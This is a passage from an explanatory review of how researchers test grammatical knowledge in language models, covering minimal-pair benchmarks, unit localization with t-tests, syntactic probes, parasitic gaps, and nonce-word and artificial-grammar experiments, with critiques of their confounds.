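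Dividing the probability of the grammatical sentence by that of the ungrammatical one gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels out, so the comparison works for strange messages as well as ordinary ones. If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, the grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable, a difference of 13.3 bits of surprisal.

If the messages differ, their probabilities no longer cancel. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". People say "he" far more often than they mention anyone called Cordelia. If they do so more than 10,000 times as often, then with the numbers above, a model that has learned English perfectly should give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2 similarly gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

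Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning. Differences in log probability also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. When sentences were compared across pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly. Even with corrections for length and word frequency, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. The theory predicts this poor separation even for a model that knows grammar, although some critics had taken it as evidence that models don't.

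### Common and rare words

BLiMP's templates mostly use common words, so a model might do well because it has seen similar phrases. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this by regenerating all 67 paradigms in three versions, each with nouns, verbs and adjectives from a different frequency band. The study covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, none of them trained to follow instructions. The table gives the bands on the Zipf scale, the models' average accuracy, and the share of word combinations (such as a verb with its object) that never occur in a large corpus of American English.

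| Band | Zipf value | Example of a grammatical sentence | Combinations not in the corpus | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5 to 5.5 | "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene." | 17.7% | 77.5% |
| Rare | 2.4 to 3.2 | "All fitters are lauded by most laymen." | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| Very rare | 1.2 to 2.2 | "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman." | 86.3% | 76.0% |

As the words got rarer, every model assigned the sentences lower probability, but accuracy hardly changed. Memorized phrases therefore can't explain most of the models' success.

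The change in accuracy varied widely between paradigms. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one test of the passive, which requires knowing that "lug" can take an object and "loll" can't. A verb's spelling doesn't show whether it can take an object, so a model has to learn this separately for each verb. Accuracy on agreement held up well because the endings are visible on any word. It rose by 9 points, from a low 65.5%, in sentences with an attractor inside a relative clause. White and Arase suggest that common words bring misleading associations, including stronger attractors.

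Some of the decline comes from the items themselves. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. In the paradigms where models got worse, the speakers' decisions matched the intended answer 97.7% of the time for common words but 87.7% for very rare ones, where they also said "cannot decide" about twice as often. When models were asked whether each sentence in these pairs was acceptable, their accuracy was 6.7 points lower for very rare words than for common ones. The drop shrank to 4.2 points when only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended were kept. The remaining drop suggests that rare words also cause some real errors.

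FreqBLiMP changes word frequency in both sentences together but does not match the frequencies of the two words that distinguish them, so two verbs from the common band can still differ in frequency by a factor of 100. Agreement pairs have less of this problem because both verbs are forms of the same word.

### Locating units with a t-test

Neuroscientists find the part of the brain that processes faces by comparing its activity when people see faces and when they see other objects. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied this approach to seven open models, with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as the two conditions. For each BLiMP paradigm, they did the following:

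1. Run the model on every sentence and record all the numbers in each layer's output at the last token. Each number is a unit.
2. Take the absolute values and compare the two conditions with a t-test. The t-value is the difference between the average activations, divided by its standard error:

**t = (ā₁ − ā₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)**

3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t-values.

Here ā₁ and ā₂ are the averages for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n is the number of sentences in each condition. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 2,560 units each, so the method selects 870 of its 87,040 units. This version of the test doesn't account for which sentences are paired. Testing the difference within each pair would be more sensitive because it would remove variation in topic between pairs.

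The method always returns 1% of the units, even if none of them responds to grammar, so the researchers checked whether the selection was meaningful. They split each paradigm in half and searched each half separately. The two searches shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the paradigm, whereas two random selections would share 1%. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences and labeled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was also about 1%, so units that vary a lot regardless of grammar don't explain the high overlap.

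They then compared the units for different paradigms:

| Units compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two paradigms of determiner-noun agreement ("these books") | 69% |
| Two paradigms of subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Two paradigms of anaphor agreement ("the girl" with "herself") | 23% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Agreement and a change of word that breaks no rule | 13% |
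| Agreement and other areas of grammar | 6% to 8% |

Different kinds of agreement share more units with each other than with the rest of grammar. The researchers conclude that agreement is a real category for these models. In many other linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, even paradigms within the same category shared few units. The pattern for agreement was similar in Russian and Chinese, though not for every kind of agreement. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

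To test whether the models use these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set them to zero and measured accuracy on new pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The effect ranged from 21 points in Gemma to less than one in DeepSeek. The difference between selected and random units was smaller when the researchers set the units to an average activation instead of zero, with accuracy falling by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. They used a single average over all the units in the model, which may be an unusual value for many units and so disrupt the model whichever ones they choose. The difference was also small when they set 5% of the units to zero (15.2 points against 12.7). The evidence that the models use these units for grammar in particular is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the units respond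 to the pairs.

### Ungrammatical or surprising?

Ungrammatical words are also unexpected. In the theory of Hu and colleagues, the ungrammatical sentence in a perfect pair always has higher surprisal, by about the same amount each time. This is why sentence probabilities can reveal knowledge of grammar, but it also makes it hard to find the units that detect agreement errors, because a unit that responds to any kind of surprise will pass the t-test just as well. Adding more pairs won't separate the two kinds of unit, and matching the sentences on surprisal would mean matching them on a consequence of the error.

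A better control is a change that makes a sentence surprising but keeps it grammatical. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, though the matching was loose and allowed one word to be up to ten times as frequent as the other. They checked by hand that the new sentences were grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

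The researchers point out that this is less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement and conclude that the agreement units mainly respond to grammar. But the overlap between kinds of agreement can be as low as 15%, and the overlap with other areas of grammar is only 6% to 8%, so a harmless change of noun or verb activates more of the agreement units than most grammatical errors do. Some of the overlap between kinds of agreement may be a response to an unexpected word.

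GPT-2's surprisal on "The moons emerge" suggests a stricter test. A unit that tracks surprisal should respond to that sentence, and a unit that detects errors should respond to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Because the two sentences have different nouns, the test would need many such pairs with different words.

Most of these units can't depend on one particular kind of word changing. The units found with a determiner-noun agreement paradigm that changes the noun overlapped by 86% with those found with a paradigm that changes the determiner. Repeating the search with FreqBLiMP's three frequency bands would show whether the same units also respond when the words are rare.

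A unit measured at the end of a sentence may also respond to the error's effects on later words. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, 2026) measured how much of the difference in perplexity (a measure of average surprisal) falls on the words that make one version correct and the other incorrect. In two BLiMP tasks, one on anaphors and one on which verbs need a living subject, these words accounted for at most half of the difference. They take this as a sign that models also rely on cues that linguists wouldn't expect. Some of the remaining difference may arise because a strange word makes the words after it harder to predict.

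### Units that carry number

A t-test between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is used to find units that respond to an error. It isn't designed to find units that encode whether the subject is singular or plural, because a balanced set has equally many plural subjects in both groups. Researchers can look for those units by comparing grammatical texts that differ in number, such as "the man" and "the men", or by disabling units and checking whether the model makes more agreement errors. Yair Lakretz and colleagues took the second approach in 2019 and identified individual units responsible for number agreement in an LSTM, a type of network that was common before transformers.

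In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to trace number through Pythia-70M, a very small transformer. After "the men in the park", the model should produce a plural verb such as "are", even though the nearest noun, "park", is singular. They found features for a plural noun, for a plural subject of the main clause, and for producing a plural verb. Removing these features from the activations for a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to the activations for a singular subject made it produce plural ones.

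The corresponding features for singular nouns and verbs had less influence on the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, instead of having two equal and opposite marks. The larger models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

Comparing activations alone would probably not have revealed this asymmetry, because a feature active only on "man" looks just as informative as one active only on "men". Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that Pythia-70M has more features that respond to plural nouns than features that affect the verb, so some features respond to number without being used for agreement.

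### When probes and pairs disagree

If a model needs to represent sentence structure to get agreement right, models whose activations contain clearer information about structure should do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models. They trained probes to recover a sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on, as "guests" depends on "donate". One of the probes learns a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

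**distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²**

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for the two words. The probe's score is the share of links it recovers. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary written text and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP.

Neither this probe nor the two others tested significantly predicted which models got more pairs right. The best one explained about 5% of the variation in overall accuracy and almost none of the variation in accuracy on subject-verb agreement, where structure matters most. The relationship was significant only for anaphor agreement. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe that learned only similarities between word meanings predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, where there was no reason to expect a relationship.

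The whole tree includes many links that don't matter for agreement, so Agarwal and colleagues also examined the subject-verb link in difficult sentences with attractors, and a similarly important link in two other difficult paradigms. In three of the four paradigms, for most models, recovering the right link and getting the minimal pair right coincided in only 40% to 60% of cases.

The 32 models had fairly similar overall accuracy, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The comparison of individual sentences doesn't have this problem, but it also showed little relationship. The most likely explanation is that what a probe can decode differs from what a model uses, as Sharma and colleagues found in models trained on brackets. The models may get agreement right using information that these probes don't measure.

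Other researchers have found that probes can do better than sentence probabilities. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell the grammatical from the ungrammatical sentences in minimal pairs. On syntax, the probes scored 97%. Asking the models which sentence was better gave 56%, and comparing probabilities gave results in between. The researchers conclude that models know more grammar than their outputs show.

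But the comparison favors the probe. It learns from hundreds of labeled sentences made from the same template as the test sentences, so it could pick up regularities of the template, while the probability test involves no training. The researchers corrected for how well a probe does when each sentence's activations are replaced with a random vector. This control shows whether the probe can memorize sentences, but not whether it relies on words the sentences share, because random vectors contain no information about those words. Training on one paradigm and testing on another that uses different words would be more informative.

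Direct questions also scored low partly because the models were older and smaller. In White and Arase's experiments, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model trained to follow instructions got 88% of pairs right when they asked it about each sentence, but only 59% when they compared sentence probabilities. Comparing probabilities can therefore greatly underestimate how well such models distinguish the two sentences in a pair.

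### Parasitic gaps and GPT-2

Flaws in the stimuli can change what researchers conclude about a model. A recent example concerns parasitic gaps, as in "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". This sentence has two gaps, or places where a noun is missing, one after "about" and one after "amuse", and "who" stands for both nouns. The first gap is normally ungrammatical by itself, as in "I know who the story about is likely to amuse Anna soon", but the second gap makes it acceptable, so the first is "parasitic" on the second.

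Such sentences are rare, so they matter to the debate over whether people are born with some knowledge of grammar. If a model can't learn the rule from a huge amount of text, perhaps children can't learn it from what they hear either. In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested GPT-2 on 8,064 sets of sentences and took its poor results as support for innate knowledge.

They compared the surprisal of a word that fills the second gap with the surprisal of the word that follows if the gap stays empty. The difference Δ should be positive after "who", because the sentence needs the gap. It should also be larger after "who" than after "that", which doesn't call for a gap. These are GPT-2's surprisals in bits for one set:

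| Beginning of the sentence | "you" (gap filled) | "soon" (gap empty) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother" | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
| "I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother" | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

GPT-2 fails both criteria here. But "you" is a much more common word than "soon", and across all the sets, the word that filled the gap had about 11.5 bits less surprisal on average. This difference could easily make a model that had learned the rule perfectly fail the first criterion. The second criterion subtracts one Δ from the other, which removes most of the difference between the two words.

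Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, found further flaws. "Bob's talking to" can also mean "Bob is talking to", which gives the sentence a different structure. They removed the sets with this ambiguity and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten new sets, which they checked by hand. For *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025), the same researchers had Gemini 2.5 write 40 items in eight versions each, or 320 sentences, and used the 33 items that were well formed.

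| Materials | Sets or items | Δ positive after "who" | Δ larger after "who" than after "that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Original without the ambiguity | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| First new set | 10 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Second new set | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Some of the jump in the third column comes from the new materials, which fill the gap with names or phrases such as "the campaign". These are less predictable than "you", so they raise Δ whether or not the model knows the rule. The last column is better evidence, and it also improved, though the new sets are small.

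In the second study, Pistotti and colleagues compared the surprisal of the *same* words after "who" and after "that", with each gap either filled or empty. When the second gap was empty, "who" reduced surprisal by 2.6 bits if the first gap was also empty and by 3.5 bits if it was filled. When the second gap was filled, "who" raised surprisal by 1.3 and 4.2 bits respectively. All four effects were highly significant, and the researchers conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of the rules for gaps.

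These results show that GPT-2 predicts a gap after "who" and still predicts one, though less strongly, after an earlier gap. A model that had learned only that "who" makes a missing noun more likely later in the sentence could produce the same pattern. The four tests don't show whether GPT-2 has also learned that a gap inside the subject is acceptable only if there is another gap. The original conclusion that GPT-2 had failed to learn about parasitic gaps was premature, but the new materials don't fully establish that it did learn about them.

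*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy for GPT-4 on parasitic gaps in English. GPT-2 is still useful for the debate about innateness because it was trained on much less text than newer models.

People can catch many such flaws by checking each pair. For *RuBLiMP* (2024), the Russian counterpart of BLiMP, annotators had to reject a pair if it was implausible, changed more than one feature or contained two grammatical sentences. Such checks wouldn't catch the problem with "you" and "soon", which can only be found by measuring the surprisals.

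### Pairs that a model would never write

Even well-made pairs can mislead us about a model's ordinary behavior, because they force a choice between two sentences that the model might never produce. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* by testing hypotheses they had good reason to think were false. These included the hypotheses that English-to-German translation systems often replace other nouns with the vague word "Ding" ("thing") and that they overuse the genitive case. Both errors are very rare in the systems' actual translations.

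One study paired German translations written by people with incorrect versions, made for example by replacing a random noun with "Ding". It also tested two errors that translation systems do make, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause. The table shows how often small systems, trained to imitate larger ones, scored the correct version higher.

| Error | Pairs from human translations | Pairs from machine translations |
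|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for another noun | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Wrong genitive | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing "un-" | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 71.3% | 86.3% |

The systems preferred the wrong genitive in almost 9% of pairs built from human translations. These translations were unlike anything the systems would have written, and the systems' scores for such unfamiliar text were a poor guide to what they normally write. A researcher who saw only the 9% figure might therefore wrongly report that the systems had a problem with the genitive. Vamvas and Sennrich instead built the pairs from the output of other translation systems. This nearly eliminated the two false findings, while the real errors still showed up.

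Machine-written pairs are not suitable for every purpose. Unusual sentences are useful for testing how a model handles unusual input, or whether a rule holds even in nonsense. To study what the model does in normal use, researchers should use sentences that resemble those it normally reads or writes.

BLiMP's templates produce some odd sentences, so a unit might respond differently to grammatical errors in ordinary text. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore repeated their search for units on three other collections of minimal pairs, including natural sentences. The units they found overlapped with those from BLiMP significantly more than expected by chance, so at least some of the BLiMP units also respond to errors outside the templates.

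## Evidence from invented words and artificial grammars

Even the rarest words in FreqBLiMP have meanings, and a model has probably seen most of them. Psycholinguists can remove the effects of both meaning and frequency by inventing words. A nonce word such as "dranter" follows the spelling rules of English but means nothing. If a unit responds only to grammar, it should respond to a grammatical sentence full of nonce words about as strongly as to an ordinary sentence.

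### One sentence in four versions

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Normal | The painter washed the brushes in the kitchen |
| Grammatical but meaningless | The comma married the elbows in the invoice |
| Jabberwocky | The dranter wolshed the prilves in the kimben |
| Nonce-word list | kimben the wolshed in dranter the prilves the |

The best-known meaningless sentence is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from 1957. Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's 1871 nonsense poem, replace content words with invented ones. They keep function words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed" and "-s", so a reader can tell that one "dranter" did something to several "prilves".

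What a comparison isolates depends on the two versions:

- **Normal and meaningless:** whether the words make sense together. The grammar is the same and all the words are familiar.
- **Meaningless and Jabberwocky:** whether the content words are familiar. This includes their meaning, their frequency and how the tokenizer splits them.
- **Jabberwocky and list:** word order. The words are identical, so their strangeness alone can't explain a difference.

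Comparing the normal sentence with the nonce-word list changes all of these at once.

### Finding "language units"

Neuroscientists compare responses to sentences and strings of invented words to find the brain's language areas, whose exact position differs from person to person. People read both in a scanner, and the areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network. Damage to these areas impairs language but leaves arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

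AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with ten language models. They ran each model on 240 sentences and 240 nonce-word strings, all 12 words long. They then used a t-test to pick 1% of the units, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with minimal pairs, choosing those that responded more strongly to the sentences than to the strings.

Disabling these units severely impaired the models' language abilities. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of randomly chosen units were disabled instead. Disabling only 0.125% of the units had a large effect on three language benchmarks (Cohen's *d* of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units).

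AlKhamissi and colleagues then measured the units' responses to new sentences, scrambled sentences, Jabberwocky and scrambled Jabberwocky. The brain's language network responds most strongly to sentences, least strongly to scrambled Jabberwocky, and somewhere in between to the other two. The models' units showed a similar pattern on average. They also responded more to language than to equations, computer code or random characters.

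An average over many units doesn't show what any one of them encodes. Suppose that half of the units respond only to familiar words and the other half only to grammatical order, each with an activation of 1. The average is then 1 for sentences, 0.5 for scrambled sentences, 0.5 for Jabberwocky and 0 for scrambled Jabberwocky. This is the same ranking as in the brain, although no unit responds to both properties. Finding out what each unit encodes would require reporting the four responses for each unit.

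Still, selecting units by contrasting sentences with nonce-word strings doesn't guarantee that their responses will match the brain's. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained two small transformers and used this contrast to select language units in both. One model was also trained to make neighboring units behave alike. Its responses mostly matched the brain's, and the ordinary model's matched less well.

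The experiments that disable units don't separate grammar from familiarity either. A model that can no longer recognize words will also fail at grammar, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their damaged models can't do any task presented in words. Minimal pairs seem to find more specialized units. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues used pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are" to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each language task. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the other sentence in the pair reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on reasoning tasks. They used larger models and a smaller share of units than the earlier study, so the stimuli may not explain the whole difference.

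Brain research also suggests caution about scrambled sentences. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* reports that the brain's language network responded as strongly to "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts" as to the correct sentence. People can apparently repair such a sentence as they read. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* uses backward sentences, which keep related words close together but are hard to repair, and concludes that the network needs input whose syntax readers can reconstruct. A language model may also be able to repair a lightly scrambled sentence, so a word list used for comparison should be thoroughly scrambled.

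Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for brain areas that respond consistently to a concept whether people see it in a sentence, a word cloud or a picture. Language models' activations predicted brain activity better in the more consistent areas, even where sentences caused only a weak response. Comparing responses to sentences and nonce words could miss these weakly responding areas.

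### Syntactic probes and Jabberwocky

Probes that recover a sentence's dependency tree might rely on meaning. In "The painter washed the brushes", a probe could link "washed" to "brushes" because brushes are things people wash. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on similar sentences with many of the content words replaced by nonce words. The 1,361 nonce words had regular English endings and matched the originals in part of speech.

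All the probes did worse. One kind recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although with BERT it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word and its position. The other kind predicted distances in the tree. For BERT, the correlation between its predictions and the true distances had been 0.078 higher than for a baseline that ignored the words, and this lead shrank to 0.037. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

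Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. A probe trained on normal sentences is likely to use meaning if meaning helps. A fairer test would also train the probe on Jabberwocky, but they didn't have enough nonce words for that.

Later researchers built nonsense sentences from real words instead of invented ones. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced content words in five languages with words that occur in the same grammatical position elsewhere. Their program also corrects the result, for example by changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaces "apple". Annotators judged 73% to 87% of the sentences grammatical, depending on the language, compared with at most 36% for an older method. The probes again did worse on the nonsense sentences but kept most of their accuracy, so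 they probably track syntax to a considerable extent.

Nonsense is hard to predict, which might by itself reduce a probe's accuracy. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found little sign of this in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT. A word's surprisal hardly affected whether the probes found its syntactic link, whereas putting just three words between a subject and its verb reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. But the experiment included no nonce words, which are more surprising than most words in ordinary text. Researchers could measure how much of the 2021 drop came from the nonce words themselves by running the same probe on two versions of the same sentences, one with misplaced real words and one with nonce words.

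### Rules that count words

Researchers can also invent the grammar. In human languages, rules apply to phrases, whatever their length, and phrases can contain other phrases. No known language has a rule such as "put the negative in fifth place". Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use different neurons for these two kinds of rule, called hierarchical and linear. They built nine grammars of each kind from English, Italian and Japanese words. Here are four of the English ones:

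| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statement (hierarchical) | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Passive (hierarchical) | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a |
| Negative in fifth place (linear) | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Reversed statement (linear) | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |

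Six models saw ten labeled examples from a grammar and then judged a new sentence by answering "Yes" or "No". To estimate how much each neuron mattered, the researchers compared a sentence with its partner from the other column:

**effect ≈ gradient × (activation on the partner − activation on the sentence)**

The gradient here is that of the model's preference between the two answers. They kept the top 1% of neurons for each grammar.

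Hierarchical grammars shared many more of these neurons with each other than with linear grammars. Disabling the neurons for one type of grammar reduced accuracy more on that type than on the other. This held for English and Italian in Llama 3.1, Mistral and the larger of two Qwen 2 models, but not in Llama 2 or the smaller Qwen 2 model. It held only sometimes for Japanese.

However, the hierarchical sentences are also ordinary English, and the linear ones are unlike anything in the training data, so the neurons might be separating familiar from unfamiliar text. To test this, the researchers replaced every English word with a nonce word, using the same replacement each time a word appeared. The models' accuracy fell closer to chance but was still somewhat higher on the hierarchical grammars. The neurons for hierarchical English overlapped strongly with those for hierarchical nonce sentences,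 and disabling the neurons for hierarchical English reduced accuracy on the nonce versions. Familiarity is therefore unlikely to fully explain the separation.

The sentences have another confound, which nonce words don't remove. In the examples for all six English grammars, the last word alone is enough to determine the answer. Hierarchical sentences that break the rule end in "a" or "the". Each linear grammar has a different telltale ending, such as "doesn't" or, in the reversed statements, a noun. Neurons that favor "No" after a final article would help with all the hierarchical grammars and none of the linear ones, even if they had nothing to do with hierarchy.

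The nonce versions keep this cue, because the nonce word for "a" appears wherever "a" did. But nothing marks that word as an article, so neurons that detect English articles shouldn't help much. The overlap between neurons found with English sentences and those found with nonce sentences is therefore better evidence for something abstract than the overlap within English. A simple improvement would be to use incorrect sentences that end just like the correct ones, such as "woman a reads a chapter".

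### An artificial language with a known answer

Researchers can also use an artificial language to check a measuring method before they apply it to a real model. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model represents "walk" used as a verb as just "walk" plus "verb", or adds something specific to the combination, called an interaction. Nobody knows the right answer for English, so they started with artificial languages in which they had set the answer themselves.

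Each language has 60 word forms, four classes (like noun and verb) and 400 contexts. Every form occurs 24 times in every class, each time in a different context, so form and class can't be confounded. The probability of the next token is

**P(next token) = softmax(s × [w₁ × item + w₂ × class + w₃ × interaction + w₄ × context])**

Here *item* is the contribution of the word form, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the constant s controls how uneven those probabilities are. The researchers set the weights, and if w₃ is zero, the combination of form and class has no effect beyond the separate effects of each. They trained 37,800 small networks on such languages, varying these weights and the size of the network.

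To measure what a network had learned, they averaged its activations for each form i in each class c and split the average M into four parts:

**M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)**

The overall average is μ, α is the difference between the form's average and μ, β is the difference between the class's average and μ, and γ is the interaction, which is whatever remains. Suppose a single neuron has an average activation of 7 for "walk" as a verb and 3 for each of "walk" as a noun, "run" as a verb and "run" as a noun. The overall average is 4. "Walk" averages 5, so its α is 1, and verbs average 5, so their β is 1. Adding μ, α and β gives 6, so the interaction for "walk" as a verb is 7 − 6 = 1.

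The researchers first checked this measure on made-up activations, with no network involved. When the interaction accounted for 10% of the structure, the typical measured value was 10.1%. When there was no interaction, the typical value was zero, and the measure falsely detected an interaction in about 5% of cases, the intended rate.

Although the language had no interaction, the measure detected one in the trained networks in 45% of the runs with ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The interaction was small, typically 0.6% of the structure in the widest networks. It can arise because a ReLU neuron may become active only when two inputs occur together. If "walk" adds 1, "verb" adds 1 and the neuron subtracts 1 before the ReLU step, its activation is 1 for "walk" as a verb and 0 for everything else. Networks without a nonlinear step never had an interaction.

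An interaction in a real model therefore doesn't prove that the word behaves unusually in the training data. Houghton and colleagues then measured six pretrained models on 78 English words that can be nouns or verbs, and the interaction accounted for 10% to 24% of the structure. This is far more than in the artificial case, but transformers have many nonlinear steps, so it's unclear how much of the interaction the architecture would produce by itself.

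### Spiky words and women's names

Nonce words are also useful for studying sound and spelling. People tend to match invented words like "takete" with spiky shapes and "maluma" with round ones. They are also more likely to think an invented name is a woman's if it ends in a vowel. *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) looked for neurons behind these associations in GPT-2 XL.

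People in the experiment called the round-sounding words round 83% of the time and the spiky-sounding ones 37% of the time. GPT-2 XL showed no such preference. It tended to continue sentences about "Pelcra" with a woman and those about "Pelcrad" with a man, but with only 16 pairs the effect was borderline (p = 0.053).

The researchers used half of their materials to find the neurons that contributed most to the right answer and the other half to test them. The effect on names, measured as the difference between the scores of the right and wrong words, was 0.51. Disabling the top 50 neurons reduced it to 0.03, and doubling their activations raised it to 1.13. Doing either to 50 random neurons gave 0.52. For shapes, disabling the top neurons made little difference.

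Duan and colleagues conclude that the model has specialized neurons for the abilities it has, but not for those it lacks. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because disabling neurons can't remove an effect that isn't there. The result for names is better evidence, but it may not be about sound. Many women's names in the training data end in "a", so the neurons may respond to a final token that contains this letter. Comparing names that end in other vowels with names that end in consonants would help separate sound from spelling.

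### Strange tokens

Tokenizers usually split nonce words into pieces, and some of these have meanings. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gives two examples from Italian. An Italian reader would see both as nonce words, but GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real ending for small things, which gives the model a hint about the meaning. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", which give few clues.

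Some words used as nonce words are real words. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the Jabberwocky sentence "After the bonter melivered the perlen he messed to weer on colmition", in which "perlen" is German for "pearls" and "messed" is English. *Testing the unitary theory of language lateralization using functional transcranial Doppler sonography*, a study of people, includes the sentence "The tarben yipped a lev near the kruss". "Yipped" is an English verb for the bark of a small dog, and the lev was Bulgaria's currency. English-speaking participants may not recognize all of these words, but the training of a model on web text probably covered them.

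Models also represent whether something is a real word. Classifiers in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) could distinguish real words from nonwords using a model's activations. They were most accurate in the middle layers and at the word's last token, and most of the real words they misclassified as nonwords were rare or complex. A unit that responds to whether a word is real would easily pass a test that compares sentences with strings of nonce words, even if it had nothing to do with grammar.

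Models can still interpret some unfamiliar words correctly. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), models could learn from context that an invented word names a container and then, like people, take it to mean the contents, just as "kettle" refers to the water in "the kettle is boiling". But they didn't extend every rule to invented words. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" rather than "the asleep cat", and they apply the same restriction to invented adjectives that resemble "asleep". The models did so only for familiar adjectives. Invented words can therefore show what a model has generalized, but failures are harder to interpret than successes.

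The most useful control is to put the same invented words in both conditions, as in Jabberwocky and its scrambled version, so that every word is equally strange in both. The tokenizer may split a word differently only if the word moves to the start of the text.

Repeating an experiment with new nonce words shows how much the results depend on the words chosen. *COMPS* (2022) replaced its four nonce words with random strings of alternating consonants and vowels. The overall results were similar, but the models' choices changed about 20% of the time.

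Sentences made of misplaced real words, like those by Arps and colleagues, avoid most of the splitting problem. The simplest way to make them is to shuffle words that have the same part of speech and ending, as in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026). But this can put "sleeps" where the sentence needs a verb that takes an object, and a unit may respond to that error.

Another solution is to skip the tokenizer. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) does this by inventing embeddings instead of spellings and giving them to the model as single tokens. In Llama 3.2, the invented embeddings were about as far from the center of the real ones as real words are (1.114 versus 1.111), but they were much less similar to their nearest neighbor in the vocabulary than real words are (0.226 versus 0.684). The model chose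 "a" before nearly all the embeddings close to words that start with a consonant, and "an" before most of those close to words that start with a vowel. These results can't be explained by how the tokenizer splits invented words, but the inputs are unusual in another way, because no text could produce them.

Rare real words would be an easier control. Like nonce words, FreqBLiMP's "enterprisers" and "gasman" probably split into several tokens, but they have meanings. If a unit responds to them as it does to common words, and differently to nonce words with the same number of tokens, splitting alone can't explain the difference.

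## Evidence from crossed designs

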